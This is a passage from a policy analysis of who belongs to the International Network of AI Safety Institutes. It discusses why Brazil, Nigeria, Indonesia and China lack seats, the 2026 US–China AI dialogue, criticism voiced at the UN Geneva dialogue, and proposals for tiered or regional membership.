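Brazil's best candidate for an equivalent body is Inmetro, the national measurement and standards agency. According to CEBRI, Inmetro's scientific metrology directorate researches the safety and reliability of AI, and by September 2025 the agency had recently opened an AI centre. Measurement agencies also took part in the American and French work. Inmetro would probably have met the American requirement for an "equivalent government-backed scientific office" more easily than anything Kenya had. But the centre was new in 2025, so Brazil may have had less to offer a year earlier.

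The Brazilian government knew about Britain's AI Safety Institute. Its national AI plan, *IA para o Bem de Todos* ("AI for the good of all"), compares public investment in several countries, and its figure for Britain, R$18 billion over ten years, includes the creation of the institute.

Brazil's Congress was more interested in regulation. In December 2024, a few weeks after the San Francisco meeting, the Senate approved Bill 2,338/2023, which would create a national system for governing AI, with a central authority to audit AI systems, set standards and punish companies that broke the rules. The bill was still before the lower house when ITS Rio and CEBRI published their proposal. The authority would resemble the EU AI Office more than the other members' institutes, but the EU's membership shows that a body with regulatory powers can join.

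ITS Rio and CEBRI wanted a separate institute that would advise rather than regulate. They called it an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute because they thought the first institutes had focused too much on risk and that the Paris summit had moved the debate towards economic benefits. It would adapt existing testing methods to Brazil and work with institutes abroad, including those in the network. It would be independent, with neither the government nor companies in sole control.

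That independence could help the institute win trust in Brazil but make it harder to join the network, whose members describe themselves as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". To qualify, the institute would at least need an official task from the Brazilian government. The proposal is an exploratory paper for debate, not government policy. Microsoft, a large AI company, paid for part of it, which raises a question about the proposal's own independence.

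*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, reported that Brazil had announced an institute for environmental applications of AI at the Paris summit. Even if it did, the institute would not necessarily test models for safety, and seven months later CEBRI wrote that Brazil had no safety institute. The article also describes a network programme to set up small institutes or regional hubs in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, which would matter a great deal to Brazil. This claim is also uncertain, because the article attributes the programme to the CSIS study, which came out before the network had met, and neither the U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet on the launch nor UK AISI's account of July 2026 mentions one.

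It is unclear whether the Brazilian government ever wanted to join the network. Brazil did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul, so it was formally less involved than Nigeria or Indonesia the week the plan for a network became public.

### Nigeria

Nigeria had a state AI centre three years before Britain created the first safety institute. Digital Policy Alert dates the National Centre for AI and Robotics to November 2020 and places it under the government's information technology agency. The OECD's *National Centre for AI and Robotics* (2025) describes its purpose as promoting research on new technologies and their practical use in Nigeria. This is different from testing frontier models, but the centre is a government-backed scientific office, which is hard to say of the diplomatic office that appears to hold Kenya's seat. If the organisers had mainly wanted an African member with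 a technical body, Nigeria would have been a reasonable choice.

Nigeria was also a little ahead of Kenya on strategy. In April 2024, five months before the United States named the network's members, about 120 Nigerian experts met for four days to write the first draft of a national AI strategy. Responsible AI and governance were two of the draft's five pillars. Kenya did not publish its strategy until March 2025.

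NCAIR (2026), a compilation on the centre's website, covers the strategy's first two years. Most of it is about training, start-ups and investment, such as the 700,000 people reached by AI courses and the $1.85 billion in investment commitments. The safety entries include Nigeria's contribution to the International AI Safety Report, a draft code of practice for AI, a platform in Lagos for assessing generative AI, and a group called AI Safety Nigeria that works through education and community-building. The contents list doesn't include a safety institute or anything that points to an attempt to join the network. The compilation is broad enough to include Africa's first AI-themed feature film, so it would probably have included an institute if Nigeria had one.

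The National AI Trust is the closest Nigeria has to a new safety body. Tech and Biz reported that the federal cabinet had approved it and that design work had begun. Independent trustees would try to ensure that developers and users of AI acted safely and that its benefits reached all citizens. The minister, Bosun Tijani, presented the plan at a two-day meeting at Warwick Business School in London, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Bosun Tijani launches Nigeria’s AI trust vision in London*. The NCAIR compilation lists the trust as established, though this may mean only that the cabinet has approved it. The trustees could demand tests, but somebody else, perhaps the existing centre, would have to run them.

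The network could have used Nigerian staff immediately. Most of the world's Yoruba speakers live in Nigeria, and Yoruba was one of the languages in which Llama 3.1 did badly in the pilot exercise. NCAIR also lists more than 6,000 hours of Nigerian speech data and a government-backed multilingual language model, N-ATLAS. The later exercises left Yoruba out, so Nigeria's absence, whatever the reason for it, is a clear case of the small membership affecting what the members could test.

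### Indonesia and its neighbours

Indonesia joined both summit texts but has no known safety institute. Brookings (2025) says its delegate to the British summit was Hammam Riza, president of KORIKA, a body for collaboration between AI researchers and industry. Indonesia therefore had a technical contact in the summit process from the start, but no obvious government laboratory to represent it.

In 2025 Indonesia's deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, spoke in favour of something that sounds similar to the network. After meeting Dawn Song, an AI security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, he said they had discussed "the importance of establishing a network of AI security institutions". He wanted it to bring together government agencies, universities, companies and civil society, and to exchange good practice and safety standards. The report by the state news agency, Antara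 News (2025), does not mention the International Network, which already existed. Patria may have meant a domestic network, since he also called for an advisory body of scientists and lawyers. His remarks show interest in the idea but are not evidence that Indonesia asked to join.

Indonesia's government has been slow to settle even its domestic AI policy. It planned to have a national framework by mid-2025, then by early 2026, and then by the end of 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia must utilize existing laws as it waits national AI framework* (November 2026). The framework consists of two presidential regulations, one on a road map to 2029 and one on ethics. The same newspaper's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (September 2026) described both drafts as finished and waiting for the president's signature.

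The drafts suggest why outside testing would be useful to Indonesia. The Telegraph India's *Indonesia eyes AI rollout across key programmes, including $15 billion free-meal scheme* reports on a draft, seen by Reuters, in which the government wants to use AI in the free-meals programme to design menus, monitor kitchen hygiene and detect irregularities. Government bodies would have to report risks such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, but that is different from testing a system before using it. Indonesia is also likely to depend on systems from elsewhere. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI in Jakarta, told Reuters that the country might remain a consumer of foreign companies' products. This could explain why nobody thought of Indonesia as a "key partner" in the science of testing, but it also gives Indonesia a good reason to care how that science develops, because a buyer that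 cannot check a product has to rely on the seller or on another government.

In October 2026 Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, endorsed building safety into AI systems from the design stage, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026). Her endorsement does not settle who in Indonesia would check whether a developer had done so.

Some of the help may come from within Southeast Asia. In October 2025 the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to create their own AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). Indonesia and the Philippines belong to it. Its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described it as a platform for cooperation on subjects including capacity building, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*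 (2026).

The ASEAN network is close to the regional body that Adan and her colleagues had in mind, but it is not a member of the international one. Singapore belongs to both and could pass methods on to its neighbours or raise their concerns with the other members, but it doesn't have to do either. The second joint testing exercise included Malay, which is closely related to Indonesian, so Indonesian evaluators could probably reuse part of that work. They would still need to check it against Indonesian usage, law and scams.

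The Philippines could base such work at the Advanced Science and Technology Institute, a research body within its science department. Brookings lists one of the institute's specialists, Elmer Peramo, alongside Riza, so its staff already have contact with others who work on AI safety in the region, though this falls far short of a testing programme.

### Non-members in San Francisco

Some governments without a seat may have sent scientists to the network's first meeting in November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in its fact sheet that "scientists from non-Network governments" would join the members' experts for two days of discussion, but did not name the governments. The department issued the fact sheet as the meeting opened, so it is evidence only of whom the hosts expected. The unnamed governments could have been Brazil and Nigeria, or equally Germany and Switzerland, so the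 fact sheet cannot show that the hosts made up for the small number of developing countries among the members.

These visitors had a limited role. Before the meeting, the members had agreed on a mission statement and a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. In the joint statement, they said that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of participant, repeated over time and reproducible. The visitors could not change these six principles, but the members planned to ask the experts at the meeting how to put them into practice.

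Some countries outside the network could also benefit from American funding. USAID, the American aid agency, set aside $3.8 million for that financial year to support safe and responsible AI in the countries where it worked, including research on synthetic content. However, the United States decided how to spend the money.

The members reserved the discussion of governance for themselves, so if anyone in San Francisco raised admitting more countries, the governments with the most to gain were not guaranteed a part in the discussion.

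## China: an advanced developer outside the network

China's absence is the hardest to explain if the organisers chose the network's members for their technical ability. The Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Chinese companies build models close to the frontier. On 20 November 2024, the day the members first met in San Francisco, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that works through a problem at length before answering. TIME described it as possibly the first to rival o1, a similar model from the American developer OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, still thought the United States was ahead, but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

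Chinese organizations were testing AI models as well as building them. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. The lab had also produced SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that include requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank inside the industry ministry, had its own testing platform, Fangsheng.

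Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) cautioned in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the quality of Chinese evaluations was sometimes unclear, and that some of them tested for answers that might damage China's national image. But Kenya was admitted to the network without any comparable work, so a lack of technical capacity cannot explain why China was not.

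ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out that the Chinese government had not designated a national institute by the week of the meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) concluded that this had at least partly kept China out of the network. However, the organisers admitted Australia and Kenya without requiring one, which weakens that explanation.

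DigiChina also reported three explanations that observers had discussed in private. Bureaucratic friction or the lack of a precedent might have slowed Beijing down, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina presented these explanations as guesses. The second explanation fits best with what American officials were saying at the time.

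### American remarks about China

None of the American announcements and press reports cited here contains an official reason for leaving China out. Several Americans talked about China around the time of the meeting, and readers could easily mistake their remarks for an official reason.

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader in the US Senate, recorded a message for the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. According to TIME, he emphasised that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". The network does not make rules, and as a senator Schumer had no formal part in choosing its members. But an official Chinese delegation at the meeting would have found his message unwelcoming.

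The day before the meeting, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI at least as capable as humans at every mental task. The recommendation reflects the mood in Washington, but it isn't evidence about the network.

Statements by Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, are a better guide, because her department announced the list of members. In September 2024 she told the Associated Press that "we are aligned in wanting to avoid" some risks, such as the use of AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* quoted her as saying that every country ought to be able to work together to prevent them. Yet in her department's announcement of the meeting she spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". She did not say so herself, but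 she may have wanted to cooperate with China on a few extreme dangers and build the network with friendly countries.

In the press, *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) also described the participants as officials from a number of American allies. Adan and colleagues came closest to giving a reason for China's absence. They wrote that members, particularly the United States, had raised concerns about China misusing AI, but they described this as an obstacle to admitting China later, not as the official reason for the first list.

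### Chinese experts in San Francisco

In the same September interview, according to ABC News, Raimondo said the hosts had not yet decided which other scientists might attend. Adan and colleagues took this as a hint that she might invite Chinese scientists, although she did not mention nationality in the published quotation.

DigiChina reported that individual experts from Chinese institutions that work on AI safety joined some of the San Francisco meetings. It did not name them or say who had invited them, and it is unclear whether any of them spoke for the Chinese government.

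Britain had done something similar at Bletchley, where it invited Chinese government representatives to only some meetings. So the hosts had a workable way to include Chinese experts while keeping them out of sensitive sessions. Any security worries they had were evidently not serious enough to exclude Chinese experts altogether.

### Associate status or observer status

Adan and colleagues suggested two ways to give China a lasting but limited role, as part of a wider scheme of membership tiers. They discussed the drawbacks of a larger network in general rather than for each option, but some clearly apply more to one option than the other.

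The first option was to make the Chinese government an associate member. Its officials could join working groups and use some shared resources, but not vote. The other members could then work with China on common interests without having to deal with it on subjects such as human rights.

The main objection is that members might not want to give a rival techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, since these help developers as well as testers. This is a real problem for secret work on weapons or cyber-attacks, but a much weaker objection to the joint exercises, since the members have published the reports. Adan and colleagues themselves listed several kinds of information that carried very little risk, including evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident. The members could have given an associate access only to these, though some might still have refused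 to meet with the Chinese government at all.

The second option was to admit particular Chinese institutions or individuals as observers, who could advise on some projects but would have no formal part in decisions. Adan and colleagues named Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and a policy institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing as possible partners. They also named four academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

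However, these institutions are not very independent of the state. CAICT belongs to a ministry, and Singer and colleagues noted that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials. A member that refused to work with the Chinese government would gain little by working with one of its ministries' think tanks. Adan and colleagues also warned that too many observers could make the network unwieldy. They thought short projects would suit Chinese institutions best, since a failed collaboration would end with the project. That seems sensible, and the members would have risked little by trying it. They have not published a decision to try either option.

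### China's counterpart organisation

Three months after the San Francisco meeting, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), an organisation that foreign institutes could talk to. It debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. An official list of side events described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies. DigiChina listed eight members:

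- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- Shanghai AI Lab
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also sits under the industry ministry

All the institutions that Adan and colleagues had suggested as observers were therefore part of it, directly or through Tsinghua, and both Yao and Xue were on the launch programme. The similarly named Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was not on the list, although it appears to evaluate Chinese models.

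On its website, CnAISDA described its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world". Singer and colleagues found that it also advised the government but, unlike the American and British institutes, did not test models itself. They also found that it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. It used Tsinghua's telephone number and address.

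It is also unclear how official CnAISDA is. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister who promoted it, said it was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine its exact relationship with the government. That could matter if the members insisted on "government mandated offices", though they had already accepted Kenya's diplomatic office, which does not test models either.

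CnAISDA shared a text with six proposals at the Paris event. It proposed making the United Nations the central platform for consultations on governing AI, with the world's safety institutes sharing good practice alongside it. It also proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might cause a catastrophe, shared testing platforms for developing countries, and the establishment of "international AI security research networks". The text does not mention the very similar network that ten governments had just launched.

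Singer and colleagues reported that the British institute had already approached Chinese organisations and that Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The United States was more reluctant. The Commerce Department had put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it, and members of Congress had proposed limiting AI research with China. CAISI's task of assessing the AI systems of "adversaries" presumably covers China's. If the network's members do admit newcomers by consensus, American opposition alone would keep China out, even if Britain and Singapore wanted to admit it.

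CnAISDA was still active in 2026. On 18 July it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI evaluation and standards, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The network's members met in Seoul that month, and the membership had not changed. China still had no seat despite having created a counterpart organisation, so the lack of an institute is a less convincing explanation for its absence in 2024, though China may never have asked to join.

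The members would also have had trouble knowing which Chinese body to test with. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found in 2026 that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It counted CnAISDA among at least nine Chinese bodies with an interest in the subject, including several ministries, the security services and the army.

### What Beijing has said

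None of the Chinese government statements cited here mentions the network. The closest is a general remark by foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun in September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he wanted the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system for governing AI.

China's traditional preference for the UN is weak evidence that it would have refused a seat in the network. Beijing might well dislike a group whose members the United States announced, but Singer and colleagues regarded CnAISDA as a sign that China was willing to discuss advanced AI outside the UN.

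### The US–China dialogue of 2026

By 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI safety directly. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

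The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, but the US government described the November talks as the first. The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China has kept the term "artificial intelligence" and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

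On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is less than joint testing, and could involve little more than a presentation from each side. Even so, testing before release is a sensitive subject, and the network has no public arrangement on it that covers all its members.

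Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this. The governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

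None of these accounts of the dialogue mentions the network. The most likely link between the two is staffing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions. CAISI would be an obvious candidate on the American side. China would have to choose among CnAISDA's members or give the job to someone else.

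The talks weaken the argument that testing is too sensitive for the United States to discuss with China. They may also make Chinese membership less likely, since both governments can now raise their concerns without the nine other members present. Britain and Singapore, which have had their own contacts with Chinese researchers, are not part of the dialogue.

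## How the small membership was defended and contested

Rivalry with the United States may be enough to explain why China has no seat, but it does not explain the absence of Brazil or Nigeria. The usual defence of keeping the network small by leaving out countries like these is that newcomers with little expertise might slow the work down, and some might leak what they learned. The member governments have said very little of this in public. Analysts at two think tanks made most of the argument in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and both groups also saw good reasons for the network to grow.

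### Capacity and speed

CSIS thought that the network should in principle be open to more countries, since the risks of AI cross borders, but that a larger group would find it harder to agree and act. A newcomer that shared the members' values but had no technical expertise could make joint work harder without improving it. CSIS therefore suggested that candidates first show "a minimum degree of expertise and capacity". It did not specify how much would be enough or who would judge. Its analysts were not speaking for a government, and Microsoft, whose products the members' institutes may test, paid for the study.

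Staff time was part of the concern. CSIS noted that only a small number of officials had real expertise in AI safety, and that the G7, the OECD, the UN and other bodies already competed for their attention. Helping a new partner set up a test also leaves evaluators less time for testing.

Australia and Kenya were among the network's first ten members despite having no institute, and Canada and South Korea were still setting theirs up when they joined. Australia could probably have passed a capacity test by pointing to its science agency, but Kenya would have failed any test strict enough to keep Nigeria out. If the organisers had introduced a capacity threshold after 2024, they would therefore have held later applicants to a higher standard than the first ten members.

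Little evidence suggests that the weaker members held the others back. The network completed three joint exercises in less than a year, and Kenya took part in two. Running Kenya's fraud tests burdened Singapore, but the testers gained new tasks and people who could check answers in Kiswahili. No fourth exercise is on record by October 2026, but the membership had not changed since the third, so adding members cannot have caused the gap.

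The strongest arguments for staying small, however, are that one member with few resources is easier to support than ten and that, if the members do decide by consensus, each newcomer could block a decision. But CSIS had also proposed giving more say in the network's direction to members who contributed more money, time and expertise. Under that rule, a small newcomer could hardly block the others, so the members would have less reason to refuse it.

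### Security and trust

Adan and colleagues, also writing as researchers rather than officials, added a second concern, that some new members might have weaker computer security than the existing ones or be their rivals. They had raised the same concern against sharing unreleased models. CSIS pointed out that the law might prevent institutes from sharing some information about models even with each other.

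Adan and colleagues suggested limiting the most sensitive work to a group smaller than the network. Institutes might share methods for testing national security risks only where their governments already exchanged intelligence and had the right security in place. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, but the network's other six members, including Kenya, do not belong to it. If the most sensitive material stays within a group like that, admitting Brazil to the wider network would not give Brazil access to it.

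The concern about leaks applies even less to what the ten members are known to have done together. They have not announced any arrangement for sharing unreleased models, and they published the reports on their exercises. A leaked draft of a report would have been embarrassing, but of little help to anyone trying to build a weapon.

A small group may still make it easier to be frank. In the pilot exercise, Singapore's first score on the maths test was too low because of its settings, and the three teams found the cause by reading one another's logs. An institute might not want to show its mistakes to a dozen governments it barely knows, but keeping each project small could address that. Adan and colleagues also proposed secure channels for exchanging information, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that combats money laundering. Brazil, China and India are all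 members of that body, so governments that distrust one another can cooperate on a sensitive subject when the rules are clear.

### Harms outside the laboratory

Critics of the small membership have focused more on what the tests miss. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguished between model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a cyber-attack. Deployment risks arise when someone uses a system in a particular place. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, and medical translation in a language the developer never tested. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in these ways.

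Orembo thought many safety measures implicitly depend on other institutions. A company's transparency report is useful if a regulator, a court or a newspaper can act on it. Where those are weak, a company can disclose a problem without consequence. She also cited the UN's scientific panel on AI, which had described systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A country that cannot run its own tests has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and testers elsewhere may never have tested systems in that country's languages.

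Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing AI policy for Kenya, a member of the network. She was giving her own view, not the Kenyan government's.

Orembo's argument only partly supports wider membership. More members would help with language failures, as the Kiswahili tests showed, but would do less about credit scoring, because the network tests general-purpose models and has not examined the systems lenders use. A national financial regulator is better placed to examine those. Orembo also wrote that countries outside the network deny themselves influence over the safety agenda and miss a chance to test foreign systems. This is a little unfair to those countries, since there is no public way to apply, and it overstates the benefits of membership, which does not bring access to models. Her main recommendation does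 not depend on either claim. She wanted Africa to have institutions that can produce their own safety evidence, and thought membership alone would not be enough.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) made a broader version of the case in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They found that only 26.8% of the states they measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had a dedicated safety institute. Still, more than a quarter of the states had taken some action, while only one African country had a seat in the network. A supporter of CSIS's threshold could use the 26.8% figure to argue that most African governments were not ready to join.

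Some of the risks that Segun and colleagues described would not appear in any test of a model. They worried, for example, about outsourced office work in countries such as Kenya, where an industry association counts almost two million digital workers, and about the water that data centres use in dry regions. These are good subjects for governments to discuss, but a network of testers would have little to contribute.

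Their example of facial recognition is much closer to the network's work. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that identified a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. Buolamwini discussed this research at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript made by speech recognition, she said that widely trusted test sets had often left out people with dark skin and people from developing countries. She named NIST as one source of such tests and said they had since improved. The developers had thought they were making progress because the tests contained too few of the people for whom the software failed. The same could happen with tests of language models if the testers all come from similar places.

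A third group of critics thought African governments were missing information. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argued in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a policy brief for the Washington think tank Brookings, that taking part in international safety discussions was essential for learning about risks that others would not otherwise share. They noted that researchers had got OpenAI's GPT-4 to give advice on terrorism by asking in Zulu. But that finding was public, as are the network's own reports. Members may well share more in private, but outsiders cannot know how much non-members miss.

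Wiaterek and colleagues wrote of "Africa's exclusion" from the network and did not mention that Kenya was a member. They may have overlooked this or thought that one country could not represent the continent.

These three publications share some authors. Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the African agenda, as did Sumaya Nur Adan, who had helped write the tier proposal in 2024. These critics know the subject well, but three publications from overlapping teams are weaker evidence of a widespread African view than three from separate teams would be.

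### What governments said in Geneva

The strongest criticism from governments came at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. Pakistan, South Africa and Costa Rica spoke in the session on safety, but none of them named the network. They discussed safety standards, AI governance and computing infrastructure in general, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of their views on its membership.

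Pakistan came closest to contesting the small membership. Its delegate objected that a few states and companies were setting the standards for trustworthy AI, partly through "national safety institutes", and would export them to the developing world, while most of the world had no voice. The delegate also said that a country cannot trust what it cannot assess, and asked for shared tools and pooled expertise. The previous day, Pakistan's IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, had called for shared computing resources and more investment in AI talent (Ministry of IT and Telecommunication, 2026). Pakistan wanted countries to develop safety norms through the UN, where all would take part as equals, and neither official asked for a seat among the institutes.

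Paula Bogantes, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the session, argued that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they test. In her words, "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." She said that in 2025 American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Her argument is good, but it also applies to most of the network's members, including Kenya, which did not gain computing power by joining.

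In a proposal for Costa Rica, Bogantes also said that before the next dialogue in 2027, governments should work on shared terms, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in many languages, and prepare to recognise one another's tests. The network already does some of this work, so Costa Rica could benefit from it without joining.

South Africa's delegate praised existing frameworks such as the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act, but asked for better coordinated and more inclusive governance. Orembo reported that South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect "developing-country realities". The UN transcript does not contain this point, but it jumps abruptly near the end of the speech, so the transcription software may have missed a sentence.

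Other governments made similar complaints. Brazil's delegate wanted developing countries to help shape the rules and not just follow them, and Bangladesh's delegate warned against a few countries developing standards that many must apply. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, objected in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) to "a handful of large economies" deciding how to govern AI. The British government had used almost the same words to promote the network seven months earlier.

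The speakers who named the network in the safety session were friendly to it. A researcher from Australia's science agency, who also sits on the UN's scientific panel, praised the multilingual exercise because it had produced more evidence than any one country could. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, wanted to link the UN's work to the network but warned against safety standards set by a few. Seema Malhotra, a British foreign office minister, said that Britain chaired the network and that cooperation between safety institutes was growing. She did not say whether the network would admit more countries. Delegates from Australia, France and Japan, all member countries, listed other international efforts they supported but did not mention the network.

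The meeting itself gave some support to the defenders of small groups, because nobody could have traced a fault in a maths test there. The organisers switched off speakers' microphones when their time ran out, and cut off the representative of the Universal Postal Union just as he began to describe what his organisation had done. Orembo, who supported the dialogue, thought it had limited capacity and too many competing agendas.

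Even with an open invitation, not everyone could attend. The speaker for an Indian research centre said he was reading a colleague's statement because she could not get a visa in time.

But a technical body does not have to be small. Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, told the session that countries had been exchanging weather data for more than 150 years, and that 193 now do so through common standards. Meteorologists can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, whereas AI testers are still arguing over how to score an answer, which is easier to settle in a small group. That is a reason to start with few members, but it becomes weaker as they agree on their methods.

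The co-chairs said in their summary, on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, that gaps in computing power, skills and institutional capacity affect which countries can govern AI. CSIS had started from much the same observation and concluded that countries without capacity might have to wait, while most of the critics in Geneva thought others should help them build it.

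### Three levels of membership

In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the network would admit many more participants but give them different rights, as the World Trade Organization and several other international bodies do. The table shows the three levels.

| Level | Who could join | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with a safety institute or equivalent national body | Full vote, leadership of working groups, access to all shared resources | Take part in all activities, lead groups, help run the network |
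| Associate member | Countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage | Place in working groups, access to some resources, may follow decisions but not vote | Contribute to working groups, share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Place in particular projects, access to some resources, no formal part in decisions | Give expert advice, support public engagement |

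Core members would also need strong computer security, because they could see everything. Companies could only be observers, and the members could require them to keep their existing safety promises before granting them that status. Adan and colleagues were not quite consistent about observer status, the lowest level, since they described it as for participants other than countries but gave representatives of governments without active safety work as an example.

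The scheme addresses both defences of a small membership fairly well. An associate could not block a decision or see the most sensitive material, but its staff could write tests and check translations. Adan and colleagues also suggested joint funding, so that governments that could not pay their own way could take part. Contributions might eventually depend on the size of each member's economy.

These criteria would have been difficult to apply to the existing members. Kenya would have been an associate in November 2024, since its work on AI safety had barely begun, and so would India, which was planning an institute. Australia's status would have depended on whether its science agency counted as an equivalent body. Keeping the rules vague let the members avoid having to either take away Kenya's equal standing or make an exception for it and explain to India why Kenya could vote and India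 could not.

Members of the network already use similar arrangements elsewhere, which suggests that a group can keep its core small and still give outsiders a regular place. Japan's delegate in Geneva described a Friends Group for the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7. About 70 countries and regions have endorsed the process's principles and exchange experience through the group. When France hosted the G7 in 2026, it involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. India, Brazil and Egypt had no seat in the network.

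The network has not announced any associates or observers. The official lists of July 2026 contain ten members, apparently all of the same rank. The network also has not published a minimum standard of the kind CSIS recommended. Outside scientists could attend the San Francisco meeting as guests for two days, but they received no continuing rights.

### One seat for a region

Adan and colleagues mentioned regional institutes, an idea they credited to others. These would let many countries share the cost of testing and a seat in the network. The most detailed proposals are for Africa, but they differ on where to put the institute.

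Wiaterek and colleagues wanted to work through the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had started in April 2025. They thought this would be faster than waiting for each government, since national plans can take two years or more. The council would first bring together a temporary group of existing experts to agree on a common African position and represent the council abroad. A permanent task force would then carry out research and help countries build their own units. Segun and colleagues called for an African AI Safety Institute, tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly forum at the level of the African Union. Orembo also preferred an institute that worked through the African Union, because it could build on the union's existing data policy and AI strategy.

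Kenya's plan to lead a continental effort, reported in September 2026, may produce such an institute, but the network has not offered membership to an African regional body.

The EU is the only regional member, and its role would be hard for another regional body to copy. The European Commission can speak for 27 countries on AI partly because European law gives it powers over AI companies in all of them. Neither Smart Africa nor the African Union has comparable powers. An African representative would have to consult governments with very different interests, and might have little to say until they agreed. This may matter less for technical work, since a team can test a model in Hausa or Amharic even if African governments have no common foreign policy.

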